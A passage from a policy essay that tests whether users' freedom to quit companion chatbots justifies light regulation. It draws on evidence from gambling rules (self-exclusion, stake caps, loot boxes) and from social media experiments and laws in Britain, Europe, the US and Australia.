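A woman who knows her companion is software, and has slept badly for a year and lost several friends because of it, would have a much weaker claim than any of these people. She knew that late nights would make her tired, friendships fade for many reasons, and courts seldom award damages for wasted evenings or ordinary unhappiness. She would probably lose to the argument that she could have stopped using the chatbot.

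Even so, the law already accepts that a designer can be at fault when the user chose to continue. Comparative fault divides responsibility between them, and the judge in *Calvert* found William Hill negligent although Calvert had placed every bet himself. When gamblers lost their cases, it was because the operator didn't know enough, because they would have lost the money elsewhere, or because no statute protected them. A legislature can pass such a statute, and it can require chatbots to accept a user's goodbye without first deciding how far the user was at fault for staying.

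## Gambling and loot boxes

The Australian judges who ruled against Harry Kakavas left room for a statute that would make casinos protect gamblers from themselves. Many countries have passed such statutes. Most started by requiring companies to explain the odds and making help available to gamblers who wanted to stop, measures much like lighter rules for chatbots. Several later decided that this wasn't enough and limited the games themselves. Their experience is probably the best evidence on how far a customer's power to stop can replace rules about the product.

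### The Reno model

The best-known statement of the lighter approach is the Reno model, which Blaszczynski, Ladouceur and Shaffer introduced in *A science-based framework for responsible gambling* (2004). They wanted governments, researchers and the gambling industry to agree on common principles. Hancock and Smith (2017), who criticise the model in *Critiquing the Reno Model I-IV International Influence on Regulators and Governments*, list its assumptions. These include:

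- The "ultimate decision to gamble resides with the individual", who needs to know how the games work and what playing may lead to.
- Gambling may harm a small number of players, and protective programmes should mainly target them.
- Regulators should check whether a protective measure spoils the enjoyment of recreational gamblers.
- Companies must not knowingly exploit vulnerable people.

This is close to the exit argument's first and fifth premises. The company explains the odds, and the customer decides whether to play and bears most of the responsibility for the result. In a 2011 paper, the researchers who proposed the model and several colleagues wrote that informed gamblers "assume the burden of gambling responsibly". But they also wrote that companies shouldn't develop products that encourage excessive gambling. A government would need design limits to enforce this.

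Hancock and Smith argue that governments and companies mostly acted on the part about individual responsibility. Slot machines spread, while companies wrote their own codes of practice and monitored their own compliance. They agree that gamblers are responsible for their actions, but think there are "problem gambling formats" as well as problem gamblers. They cite an argument that slot machines can put players into a "zone" where they have lost control, so their decision to sit down no longer counts as consent to the later bets.

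Their case is strongest against a version of the model first written for the Australian gambling industry's main body. That version blamed overspending on "poor decision-making and/or ill-informed choices". But better information wouldn't help a gambler whose present bias leads her to lose more than the £50 she had planned.

Shaffer, Blaszczynski and Ladouceur (2020), in *Considering the Public Health and Reno Models*, reply that critics have misread them and that their model is compatible with a public-health approach, which tries to reduce harm across the whole population. Abbott (2020), in *Gambling Control and Public Health*, reports their view that the model makes several parties responsible, not only gamblers. The model as written seems to support them, but Delfabbro and King point out in *Blame It on Reno* that policies based on responsible gambling have mostly tried to change how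 individuals behave, with few significant reforms to the products. Orford, another critic, objects that the model treats the industry as a disinterested partner in reducing harm, even though the industry has a conflict of interest.

### How well self-exclusion works

Self-exclusion is the strongest tool that still leaves the decision to the gambler. Britain's online scheme, Gamstop, opened in 2018. A person registers once, and every licensed gambling site must then refuse them for six months to five years. Graham Calvert lost in court because the judges thought he would have lost his money with other bookmakers, and Gamstop largely avoids that problem.

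Gamstop (2026) reports that 614,738 people were on the scheme in July 2026, more than half of them for the full five years. It is hard to tell whether that is a lot compared with the number of problem gamblers, because estimates of that number differ widely. The Gambling Commission, Britain's regulator, found that 2.4% of adults in its 2025 survey scored 8 or more on the Problem Gambling Severity Index, the usual threshold for problem gambling. That would be about 1.3 million people, so Gamstop would cover fewer than half of them even if everyone on it were a problem gambler. DCMS, the government department responsible for gambling, cites an earlier survey that put the rate at 0.3%, or about 160,000 people. By that estimate, Gamstop has almost four times as many members as Britain has problem gamblers. Much of the difference between the estimates probably comes from how the two surveys reached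 people.

During the 2026 World Cup, self-exclusion registrations typically fell while England were playing and rose afterwards, particularly on the next working day. People seem to exclude themselves mostly when they aren't in the mood to gamble, like the chatbot user who would set a lock in the morning but not at eleven at night.

In an Ipsos evaluation, 75% of GAMSTOP users said they had stopped gambling online and almost half said they had stopped altogether, according to SBC News' *GAMSTOP scores 75% success rate amid changing UK landscape* (2025). These figures are self-reported, and people who sign up have already resolved to change, so some would have stopped without the scheme.

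Other users keep gambling despite self-exclusion. Focus Gaming News' *10% of Gamstop users turn to unlicensed operators during self-exclusion* describes a survey of 1,703 users, nearly all of them still excluded. Of these, 471 still gambled, including 300 in person and 200 on unlicensed sites. SBC News' *Gamstop finds nearly one-tenth of self-excluded gamblers use black market* (2025) reports a later evaluation that put the share who had bet with unlicensed operators at about 8%. Many of these sites advertise themselves as "non-Gamstop casinos" to attract people who have recently asked for help to stay away from gambling. Research by the Gambling Commission treats self-excluders as one of four audiences for illegal sites.

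Because each barrier has gaps, British services now encourage people to use several. GamCare's *TalkBanStop Evaluation Report* (2026) describes a scheme that combines Gamstop with counselling and with software that blocks gambling sites on a person's devices. Most British banks will also block gambling payments on request, and customers often have to wait 48 or 72 hours to undo the block. Someone who switches it off on Friday night may have to wait until Sunday or Monday to gamble, and the urge may have passed by then.

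Exclusion from casinos also seems to reach many of the people it is meant for. *Motivating factors and barriers to help-seeking for casino gamblers*, a survey in Swiss casinos, classified 48.8% of excluded gamblers as probable pathological gamblers, compared with 11% of other customers. But Swiss casinos can exclude customers on their own initiative, so the difference doesn't come entirely from gamblers who recognised that they had a problem.

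### Voluntary and compulsory spending limits

A gambler who doesn't want to quit can set a spending limit. According to the Gambling Commission, British rules now require companies to prompt customers to set one before their first deposit. Prompting may not reduce losses, because a gambler can set a limit so high that it never stops her. *Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity* (Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring, 2019) reports a randomised trial with online gamblers in Finland. Those who received a prompt were much more likely to set a limit, but lost about as much money as those who received none.

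Norway's state gambling company, Norsk Tipping, sets a mandatory loss limit of 20,000 kroner (about €1,700) a month, or 2,000 kroner for customers aged 18 to 20. Some games have lower limits and compulsory breaks. These rules work partly because nearly every product requires players to identify themselves, and because one company runs most legal gambling.

The most detailed evidence on compulsory limits comes from Finland, where the state monopoly, Veikkaus, introduced them on its slot machines in September 2021. Marionneau, Selin and colleagues (2024), in *Availability restrictions and mandatory precommitment in land-based gambling*, analysed the company's weekly sales from 2019 to 2022. In their model, the limits were associated with a 9.2-point fall in total revenue, on an index where January 2019 is 100. Online games didn't make up for the long-term decline in machine gambling.

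The effect of the limits is hard to isolate because, during the same period, the pandemic closed the machines for months and Veikkaus permanently removed 43% of them. The data also come only from Veikkaus, so a player who switched to a foreign website would appear to have gambled less.

A narrower Finnish rule did move people to another product. In June 2021, Veikkaus began requiring identification for a popular sports bet sold in shops and limited purchases to €1,500 a day, but it didn't apply the same rules to horse racing. Sports betting fell and betting on horses rose, although some of the fall was seasonal.

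### Where the revenue comes from

The exit argument's fourth premise is that departing customers discipline bad companies. In gambling, the customers with the most reason to leave are also among the most profitable. A Connecticut study led by Rachel Volberg found that people with gambling problems made up 1.8% of residents but supplied 21.5% of legal gambling revenue and 51% of sports betting revenue (CT Mirror, 2024). They spent roughly 15 times as much per head as everyone else. If Connecticut's gambling companies helped all of them quit, the companies would lose about a fifth of their revenue.

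Gambling revenue is even more concentrated among the heaviest spenders, whether or not they have a diagnosed gambling problem. Research for GambleAware, a British charity, and *Concentration of gambling spending by product type* (2024), a Norwegian study of 39,995 customers, both used companies' own records. *Gambling consumption and harm*, a systematic review, reports similar results from surveys, including one by Grönroos and colleagues.

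| Group | Share of the people or accounts studied | Share of the money |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut residents with gambling problems | 1.8% | 21.5% |
| Problem gamblers in the study by Grönroos and colleagues | 2.8% | 18.8% |
| Biggest spenders in the same study | 4.2% | 50% |
| Biggest losers among British online accounts | 5% | at least 70% |
| Biggest losers among Norsk Tipping's customers | 5% | 39.5% |

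*The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers* (Forrest and McHale, 2024) followed about 140,000 British online gamblers for a year and had similar findings to GambleAware's. The top 5% supplied just over two-thirds of revenue, according to Vixio's *UK Study Affirms Online Gambling Dependence On High-Rollers*.

Heavy spending and problem gambling only partly overlap. In the study by Grönroos and colleagues, only 29% of the biggest spenders were problem gamblers, and more than half of the problem gamblers weren't among the biggest spenders. Some people can afford to lose a lot, while £50 a week can ruin a person with little money. Most customers lose little. In Britain, 85% of online betting accounts spent less than £200 in a year. The exit argument may well be right about those customers, but they bring in a small part of the revenue.

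Norway's figure may be lower partly because its limits prevent the largest losses. The figure also includes lotteries, where spending is usually more evenly spread, so it isn't fully comparable with Britain's. Some heavy gambling takes place on foreign sites. The Norwegian study cites an estimate that people with gambling problems accounted for 46% of turnover there, compared with 17% on legal gambling.

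### Why Britain capped stakes

Fixed-odds betting terminals in British betting shops let customers bet up to £100 on a spin of virtual roulette every 20 seconds. The maximum fell to £2 on 1 April 2019, according to the Gambling Commission's *Impact of B2 stake change*. David Mundell, a Conservative MP, said the government concluded that a £2 limit would reduce harm the most because it would prevent very high losses in one session. The government also wanted to protect players whom even moderate losses would harm.

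The arithmetic makes the point clearly. If a player stakes *s* on each spin, a spin takes *t* seconds, and the company keeps a share *h* of all stakes on average, the player's expected loss per hour is

(3,600 ÷ *t*) × *s* × *h*.

Roulette with a single zero has an *h* of about 2.7%. Someone at a terminal who always bet the maximum would therefore lose about £486 an hour on average before the cap and just under £10 after it. The loss in any one hour could be far larger by chance. A regulator can reduce the expected loss by lowering *s*, raising *t* or lowering *h*. It can also predict the effect on a given player if nothing else about her gambling changes.

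Britain had no stake limit for online slots until 9 April 2025, when it introduced a maximum of £5 a spin. A £2 maximum for people aged 18 to 24 followed on 21 May. DCMS gave its reasons in *Government response to consultation on proposals for the introduction of a maximum stake limit* (2024). Over a third of people receiving treatment through the national service named online slots among the types of gambling that had contributed most to their problems. With unlimited stakes, a player could lose control and lose a great deal of money within minutes.

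The cap is a full design limit, because a company may not offer a higher stake even to a customer who can prove that she can afford it and isn't coming to harm. But it interferes little with how most people play. Only 0.7% of players aged 25 and over bet more than £5 on most of their spins, although about 20% of customers bet more than £5 on a spin at least once a year. The cap is therefore close to the asymmetric paternalism that Camerer and colleagues recommended, if the people who have to give up an occasional £10 spin don't value it much.

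Most respondents to the consultation wanted a limit of £2 or less. Nearly all the industry representatives wanted £10 and warned that a lower cap would drive customers to illegal sites. DCMS chose £5, partly because of that risk. It also reasoned that £5 was the limit for comparable machines in casinos, and that online companies can monitor every customer's account for signs of trouble.

The lower cap for young adults was more contentious because they have the same legal right to gamble as older adults, and some respondents called it age discrimination. DCMS replied that people under 25 have the highest average problem-gambling scores, less money and brains that are still developing, and are often managing their own finances for the first time. It didn't claim that they bet more per spin, because records showed that their stakes were similar to those of older adults. Britain therefore still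 lets young adults gamble, but limits them slightly more because it doesn't treat everyone over 18 as equally able to look after themselves.

Britain has also slowed the games down. An online slot spin must last at least 2.5 seconds, and the Gambling Commission has banned autoplay, which keeps placing bets until the player stops it. Defenders of the exit argument should support the autoplay ban, because when a player has to decide on every bet, her continuing to play is slightly better evidence that she wants to.

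### What happened after the caps

Before the terminal cap took effect, the main worry was that people would lose the same money on other gambling. The Regulatory Policy Committee, which reviews the government's cost estimates, reported a forecast that the terminals would earn £980 million a year less but the industry as a whole only £540 million less, implying that about 45% of the terminals' lost earnings would move to other gambling. The Independent later reported an official estimate that £1.3 billion of the £1.8 billion people lost on the terminals each year would move, which is hard to reconcile with the other figures.

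Revenue from the terminals then fell by 45%, according to the University of Birmingham, which also credits the cap with reducing harm. But lower revenue from one kind of machine can't show that harm fell, because some players may have switched to online slots.

Norway provides better evidence on switching, because it banned slot machines in 2007. *Regulatory Measures' Effect on Gambling Participation* found that some people moved to bingo halls and foreign websites, but far fewer than had stopped using the machines. Marionneau and colleagues note that online gambling in Norway increased in the longer term, as it did in many countries without a ban.

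The early figures for the online slots cap are less encouraging. DCMS had predicted that the cap would reduce slots revenue by about 5%, but revenue in the first three months of 2026 was £773 million, 12% higher than a year earlier, according to the Gambling Commission's *Market overview* (2026). The number of active accounts rose by only 6%, so the average account was losing more, even allowing for some inflation. Revenue in the previous quarter was also up year on year, by 10%, according to the regulator's *Market impact data on gambling behaviour* (2026).

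Two other figures improved, but this may reflect a change in how some companies measure a session. The share of sessions lasting more than an hour fell from 5.9% to 4.4%, and the average loss per session fell from £4.01 to £3.82, while the number of sessions rose by 18%. If a company now counts one long evening as two short sessions, both figures could fall without anyone playing less.

None of this proves that the cap failed, because slots might have grown even faster without it. The cap was also meant to prevent sudden, enormous losses, which could become rarer even as total revenue rises. To find out whether they have, researchers would need to compare the largest individual losses before and after April 2025. Sutcliffe (2026) says in *Evaluation update* that the National Centre for Social Research is studying the cap's effects using surveys, interviews and companies' data, with the first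 findings expected by the end of 2026.

### Loot boxes

A loot box is a random reward that players can buy in a video game. In a football game, for instance, a player might pay £2 for a pack that could contain a famous striker but usually contains a footballer she doesn't want. She can open another pack immediately.

Game companies defend loot boxes by saying that nobody has to buy them, since many of the games are free and players can enjoy them without paying. When British MPs questioned Electronic Arts in 2019, one of its executives called loot boxes "surprise mechanics" and compared them to Kinder eggs. The companies' defence is a version of the exit argument in which the customer doesn't have to leave, because she can keep playing and ignore the shop. It is weaker for games that are tedious or hard to win without paying, and the first premise doesn't cover the many players who are children.

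People with gambling problems spend more on loot boxes. Zendle and Cairns (2018) found this in *Video game loot boxes are linked to problem gambling*, a survey of 7,422 gamers, and many others have found it since. *Meta-analysis of the relationship between problem gambling, excessive gaming and loot box spending* (Garea and colleagues, 2021) pooled earlier studies and put the correlation at about 0.26. The link is consistent but not very strong, since differences in gambling problems would account for only about 7% of the variation in loot-box spending.

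Researchers disagree about why loot box buying and gambling are linked. Loot boxes may teach people to gamble, people who already gamble may like loot boxes, or impulsive people may be drawn to both. In *Loot boxes and problem gambling* (2022), Spicer and colleagues asked 1,102 people who gambled and bought loot boxes whether one had led to the other. About 20% said it had, with some going from loot boxes to gambling and others from gambling to loot boxes. In *The gamblers of the future?* (2023), Brooks and Clark followed young adults for six months and found that those who hadn't gambled before were more likely to start if they had spent more on loot boxes. This is better evidence that loot boxes lead to gambling, because the spending came first, but impulsive people might be drawn to both and encounter loot boxes at a younger age.

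A game company may bear much the same responsibility whether its product creates gambling problems or only attracts people who already have them. In the first case it harms its customers, and in the second it still profits from a weakness that makes it hard for them to stop buying.

Spending on loot boxes is also concentrated. *Secondary analysis of loot box data* (Close et al., 2021) combined several surveys and found that about 5% of buyers accounted for half of the spending. Roughly a third of these heavy buyers were problem gamblers, close to the 29% that Grönroos and colleagues found among the biggest spenders on ordinary gambling. Heavy buyers didn't tend to have higher incomes, so they weren't mainly rich people who could easily afford it.

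### Belgium, Britain and Brazil

Belgium took the strictest approach. In 2018 its gambling regulator decided that paid loot boxes were gambling under existing law and threatened to prosecute companies that sold them without a licence. Some large companies withdrew loot boxes or whole games from the country. In *Breaking Ban* (2023), the legal scholar Leon Xiao found that 82 of the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Belgium still made money from random rewards four years later. Random rewards were almost as common in games rated suitable for 12-year-olds. Xiao argues that an unenforced ban can do harm because parents assume that their children are safe, and companies that ignore the law gain customers from those that obey it.

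British gambling law covers games played for money or prizes worth money. Most loot boxes fall outside it because players can't officially sell what they win. In 2022 the government decided not to extend the law and asked the industry to act instead. Ukie, the industry's trade body, published eleven principles in July 2023 and gave companies a year to apply them. Under these principles, companies should tell players that a game contains loot boxes before they download it, and shouldn't let anyone under 18 buy them without a parent's consent. *Non-compliance with and non-enforcement of UK loot box industry self-regulation on the Apple App Store* (Xiao and Lund, 2025) found that fewer than a quarter of the top iPhone games with loot boxes disclosed them.

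Both approaches therefore failed for much the same reason. Nobody was checking the thousands of developers, many of them abroad, who sell games through app stores. The weakness of Britain's rules is not a reason to prefer a ban that nobody enforces.

Brazil's law on children's online safety, signed in September 2025 and in force since March 2026, forbids loot boxes in games that are aimed at minors or that minors are likely to use, with fines of up to 50 million reais per violation. The ban applies whether or not loot boxes count as gambling. Adults can still buy them, so the law doesn't help adults with gambling problems. Enforcement will be as difficult as in Belgium unless the app stores cooperate.

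### How far chatbots are like gambling

Slots and companion chatbots both involve many small decisions. The average online slots session in Britain has 124 spins, none of which matters much, and a person can easily send as many messages in an evening. Any harm usually comes from the total, which the person never decided on. Most customers of both seem to be fine, but Britain was still willing to limit slots because a well-chosen limit would barely affect those customers.

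The comparison is weaker on revenue. A slots company earns more with every spin, whereas a flat chatbot subscription brings in the same amount however long the user chats. A chatbot company can still depend on a small group for its revenue if few users pay, as at MiniMax, and spending on tokens has no built-in limit. Nobody has published an equivalent of the Connecticut study that measures how much of a chatbot company's income comes from users who are emotionally dependent or want to stop. Companies could estimate this share by surveying their paying customers.

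The biggest difference between gambling and chatbot use is that a chatbot user stakes nothing when she sends a message. Slot machines are designed so that the average player loses money, and halving her stakes halves her expected losses if she plays as before. A chatbot user may lose sleep or neglect a friend, but she may also finish a job application or feel calmer, so halving a lonely widower's messages might leave him better or worse off.

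A conversation also has no clear unit to cap. Regulators can define a spin as everything from the press of a button to the result, but companies and officials still argued about which games counted as slots. A message might be "ok" or the whole story of a divorce. A cap of 100 messages a day would cut off someone writing a novel, but it wouldn't help a user whose companion makes her feel guilty for leaving after twelve messages. A time limit is easier to define but has the same problem.

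Users switching to less restricted products could be a greater problem for chatbots than for gambling. Most Gamstop users don't go to illegal sites, but gambling companies need licences and banks can block payments to them. Anyone can publish a chatbot, many are free, and users who find one too restrained can install another in a minute. In this respect chatbots are more like loot boxes than casinos, so Belgium's experience is a warning to lawmakers who plan to restrict chatbots without paying for enforcement.

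The ban on autoplay is easier to apply to chatbots than the cap on stakes. It only removes a feature that keeps the game going without a decision by the player, and doesn't restrict how long anyone plays. Notifications in which a character writes first have a similar effect to autoplay, because they restart a conversation the user had ended. A regulator could define this feature fairly precisely and require companies to leave it off unless a user asks for it, without limiting what users and chatbots talk about.

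## Social media

A person can leave Instagram much as they can leave a chatbot, by closing the app or deleting the account. Researchers have paid tens of thousands of people to use social media less or give it up for a while, so there is much better evidence on how logging off affects social media users than on how it affects users of companion chatbots.

### Use that people would not have planned

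*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults. Participants installed an app that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers then randomly chose some to be paid for cutting down and some to get a tool for limiting their own use.

People received $2.50 for every hour they cut from their usual social media use over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments stopped, they were still spending 12 minutes a day less on social media than the control group. Social media use is therefore partly a habit, and cutting back for a while makes it easier to use less later.

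The tool let people set a daily limit for each app. A new limit took effect the next day and blocked the app once the time ran out, much like a lock that a chatbot user might set in the morning. Nobody had to use the tool, but 89% did, and average app use in the group fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. People were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. Someone who always sticks to her plans would have no reason to pay for a tool that only takes options away.

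Allcott, Gentzkow and Song combined both results in an economic model and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, or about 48 minutes a day. This is roughly twice the effect of the limits, at least partly because in the model each day's overuse also strengthens the habit. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. Both groups can close the apps equally easily, but people in the second spend over an hour and a half a day on them that they wouldn't have chosen in advance.

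The estimate comes from volunteers recruited through Facebook adverts during the pandemic, before short videos came to dominate many feeds. Reweighting the sample to resemble the American population increased the estimate.

People can overuse social media and still be better off with it than without it. Allcott and colleagues estimate the loss from self-control problems at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year across the United States. Estimates of what Americans gain from a single platform range from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year. By these figures, the typical user would do best to keep the app but use it less, and a choice between staying and leaving doesn't include that option.

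### Why few people keep time limits on

Most large platforms and phones already offer time limits, but Allcott and colleagues report that people rarely use them, partly because companies bury them in settings menus. Apple's and Google's versions also let users override a limit immediately. In the experiment, the surveys guided participants through choosing limits that matched how much they wanted to use each app. The 89% is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if a company just added a timer.

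Some participants could extend their limit at once, some had to wait two, five or 20 minutes, and some couldn't extend it at all. A short wait might be enough to stop someone if the temptation passes quickly, and it still lets someone with a good reason carry on. People may abandon the tool if they can't override its limits.

Even a good tool for limiting use helps only people who know they need it, and participants consistently underestimated how much they would use the apps in future. Allcott and colleagues suggest that lawmakers could require regular prompts to set a limit, or a default limit that users can change. If a law only required chatbots to include a timer, companies could comply by offering one that nobody uses.

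### What happened when people left

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of leaving social media, conducted before the 2020 American election. The researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They offered about a quarter of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for one week. Afterwards, everyone reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

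People who left Facebook for six weeks felt better than those who left for one week, by 0.060 standard deviations. That would move an average person up about two places in a line of 100. The gain for Instagram was 0.041 standard deviations, which was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the many outcomes they had tested. By comparison, psychological treatments improve emotional state by about 0.27 standard deviations on average.

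People who left Facebook spent most of the time they saved on other phone apps, and people who left Instagram spent all of it that way. Someone who follows the advice to log off may therefore just switch to another app. This makes the experiment better evidence of how Instagram differs from other apps than of what life is like without a phone.

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott and three other economists paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks. Their wellbeing rose by 0.09 standard deviations. After the payments ended, they used Facebook considerably less than before and placed a lower value on it. They seem to have stayed on Facebook until then partly out of habit, or because they overestimated how much they would miss it.

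Defenders of the exit argument can reply that these effects are tiny, and that scholars still disagree about whether social media harms mental health at all. If leaving barely improves people's mood, staying can't be harming most of them much. This is a good argument against drastic rules for everyone. But the studies included only people willing to leave for the sum on offer ($25 a week in the 2020 election experiment), so they left out anyone too attached to accept. A minority may also gain a lot from leaving even if the average effect is tiny. And each participant left while their friends stayed, so the studies didn't measure the effect of friends leaving together.

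### When everyone would rather leave together

In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) tested how friends' presence on TikTok and Instagram affects users' willingness to leave, in an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students. Students first named the payment they would need to deactivate an account for four weeks, knowing that their answer might lead to a real offer. They then considered deactivating when others at their university had been asked to do the same. Finally, they considered a case in which every participating student, including them, would deactivate.

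| Average value for users, four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed when others are also asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |

So the average TikTok user wanted $55 to leave and would have given up $24 for TikTok to disappear from campus. Suppose a campus without TikTok is worth zero to her. Using TikTok along with everyone else is then worth −$24. Leaving alone would make her another $55 worse off, so being the one student without it is worth

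−24 − 55 = −$79.

She stays because −24 is better than −79. Her decision is sensible and doesn't require weakness of will, but it shows only that using TikTok is better for her than being left out. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which people feel pressure to use a product because others do, even though they would prefer that it didn't exist. Among Instagram users who wished the platform didn't exist, 76% gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying.

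The usual measure of a product's value to its users misses the trap. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) explains that this measure takes everyone else's use as given, so it counts the $55 as a benefit. The exit argument's third premise, that staying is evidence that a product serves the user, has the same flaw. The estimates of $50 billion or more per platform may be too high for the same reason.

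The fourth premise is also weaker, because a company can gain users by making non-users worse off. TikTok, for instance, doesn't show comments to people without an account, and X doesn't show them full threads.

These results come from students, who probably worry more about missing out than 50-year-olds do. The results also depend on how the question was asked. Based on what students would pay, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would be better off without the platform on campus. When asked directly, 33% and 57% respectively said they would prefer a world without it. Some of the researchers have founded a company, Nomo, that organises collective breaks from social media. Still, on both measures, at least 33% of each platform's users would rather it were gone, which is hard to explain if people stay only because they benefit.

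People in a collective trap can sometimes agree to leave together. American parents who sign the "Wait Until 8th" pledge promise not to give their child a smartphone before the end of eighth grade. The pledge takes effect only once ten families from the same grade and school have signed, so that no family has to hold out alone.

### Whether chatbots could become a trap

A companion chatbot works just as well if nobody else uses it, so someone who deletes Replika doesn't miss invitations from friends. Bursztyn and colleagues included a maps app in their experiment because it has no social side, and only 5% of students wanted a world without it. Chatbots resemble the maps app in this respect, so the argument that users can leave is stronger for them than for Instagram. But chatbot users can still have self-control problems, whether or not their friends use the same service.

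Chatbots could still trap their users if enough people took up the habit. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that evenings with friends are worth 50 units to a user and evenings with a chatbot 20. She chooses her friends. But if most of those friends start spending their evenings with chatbots, fewer of them will be free to talk, and an evening spent looking for company might be worth only 15. She then chooses the chatbot too, and each of them is 30 units worse off than when they all met up. Any one of them could easily delete the app, but that wouldn't bring the others back.

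In the earlier formula, the exit cost *k* is zero throughout, but *a*, the value of the best alternative, has fallen because of what other people do. Even a perfect export tool or cancellation page would not raise *a*.

Two findings give this some empirical support. In the ChatGPT trial that Shi and colleagues analysed, a month of personal conversations made people less inclined to take their problems to another human. In the French experiment, chatbot users spent less time with friends and family, who lost some company without having chosen a chatbot themselves. But only about one American adult in twenty uses chatbots for companionship, so a trap of this kind probably doesn't exist yet in most social circles. It would appear first where use is most concentrated, perhaps among teenagers. Companies could also create the ordinary kind of trap by adding social features, and Character.AI already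 has a feed.

Researchers could test this by repeating the campus experiment with companion chatbots. They would need to include students who don't use the chatbots, because a non-user whose friends have stopped calling may be willing to pay the most for everyone to quit.

### Europe's case against TikTok

Article 34 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create, and Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. These duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so they do not cover most companion apps.

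In February 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the act against the largest platforms, reached a preliminary view that TikTok's addictive design breaches it. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations among the features at fault. In the Commission's preliminary view, TikTok also disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it.

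TikTok already offered tools for managing screen time, but the European Commission said they didn't seem effective because they are "easy to dismiss and introduce limited friction". It also said parental controls demand time and skill from parents. In its view, TikTok has to redesign the app itself, for example by turning off infinite scroll over time and adding effective screen-time breaks, including at night.

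This is a move from user tools to design limits, and the Commission mentions vulnerable adults as well as children. The experiment with self-set limits partly supports TikTok, because a limit that blocked the app cut use by 16%. Weak tools might therefore be a reason to require stronger ones before redesigning the feed. But people who don't expect to overuse the app won't set a limit, and a change to the feed would reach them.

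Two more sets of preliminary findings followed. The July findings concerned the protection of minors, according to Isola (2026) in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*. In November the Commission objected to the way TikTok's main feed keeps recommending more of whatever a user has watched. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes how this can harm someone who watches videos about sadness, isolation or body image. An official told journalists that the investigation was "addressing a business model" built mainly on engagement, according to Martin (2026) in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*.

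None of these findings is final, and TikTok can still contest the evidence. It called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). The maximum fine is 6% of global annual turnover. TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for 2025 sales of up to $186 billion, which would make the maximum about $11 billion.

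### American laws on addictive feeds

American state laws on social media mostly cover children. New York's SAFE for Kids Act (2024) forbids platforms to show under-18s an algorithmically curated feed unless a parent consents. California passed a similar law the same year. By late 2025, nine states had passed laws on minors' use of social media, according to Bursztyn and colleagues. The New York and California feed rules don't help adults who can't stop using social media, though the Los Angeles verdict against Meta and YouTube may lead companies to make wider changes.

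NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, has challenged many state laws as violations of free speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges posts by its own standards. The Court expressly left open whether this is also true of feeds that respond only to how users behave. Addictive-feed laws mostly target such feeds, which gives states some room to regulate them.

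California's law has done fairly well in court so far. In September 2025 a federal appeals court refused to block most of it, including the rule on feeds, while the litigation continued, but it blocked a requirement to hide the number of likes on posts by default. A lower court had already blocked the law's limits on notifications at night and during school hours, partly because other kinds of apps could still send notifications at those times.

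This has mixed implications for chatbots. Even a rule about midnight notifications can fail if it singles out one kind of service, and a chatbot's message asking a user to stay is easier to defend as speech than infinite scroll is.

Lawmakers also have to separate addictive features from features people simply enjoy, since both keep users online longer. Allcott and colleagues suggest treating a feature as addictive if users would rather not have it when they choose in advance, even though they use it in the moment. A company could test a companion chatbot this way by asking users in the morning whether it may message them first that night. Users would probably choose to give the chatbot a better memory, but they might not choose the "one more thing" that kept people chatting in the farewell experiment.

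### Australia's minimum age

Australia went further than any design rule by requiring designated platforms, since 10 December 2025, to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. Children and parents face no penalties, but a company can be fined up to A$109.2 million, according to EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026).

Platforms removed 4.7 million under-16 accounts in the first half of that December, according to *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia*, from eSafety, the country's internet regulator. That is more than two accounts for every Australian aged 10 to 15. Meta removed 1,536,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts over the first year, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026).

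Surveys of children are less encouraging. eSafety found that the share of under-16s with an account fell from 52.4% just before the law took effect to 42.1% about three months after. The share who used social media at all, including without an account or through somebody else's, fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%. Half of the children who still had an account said a platform had never asked them to confirm their age. *Australia’s teen social media ban works on paper, less so in practice* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a later study that found 85% of 12-to-15-year-olds still using social media after six months.

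These are early results, and eSafety plans to follow more than 4,000 children and families for two years. In March 2026 it flagged Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube for possible enforcement. Reddit and a group called the Digital Freedom Project have challenged the law as a burden on political communication, and Australia's High Court began hearing their cases on 3 November, according to ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026).

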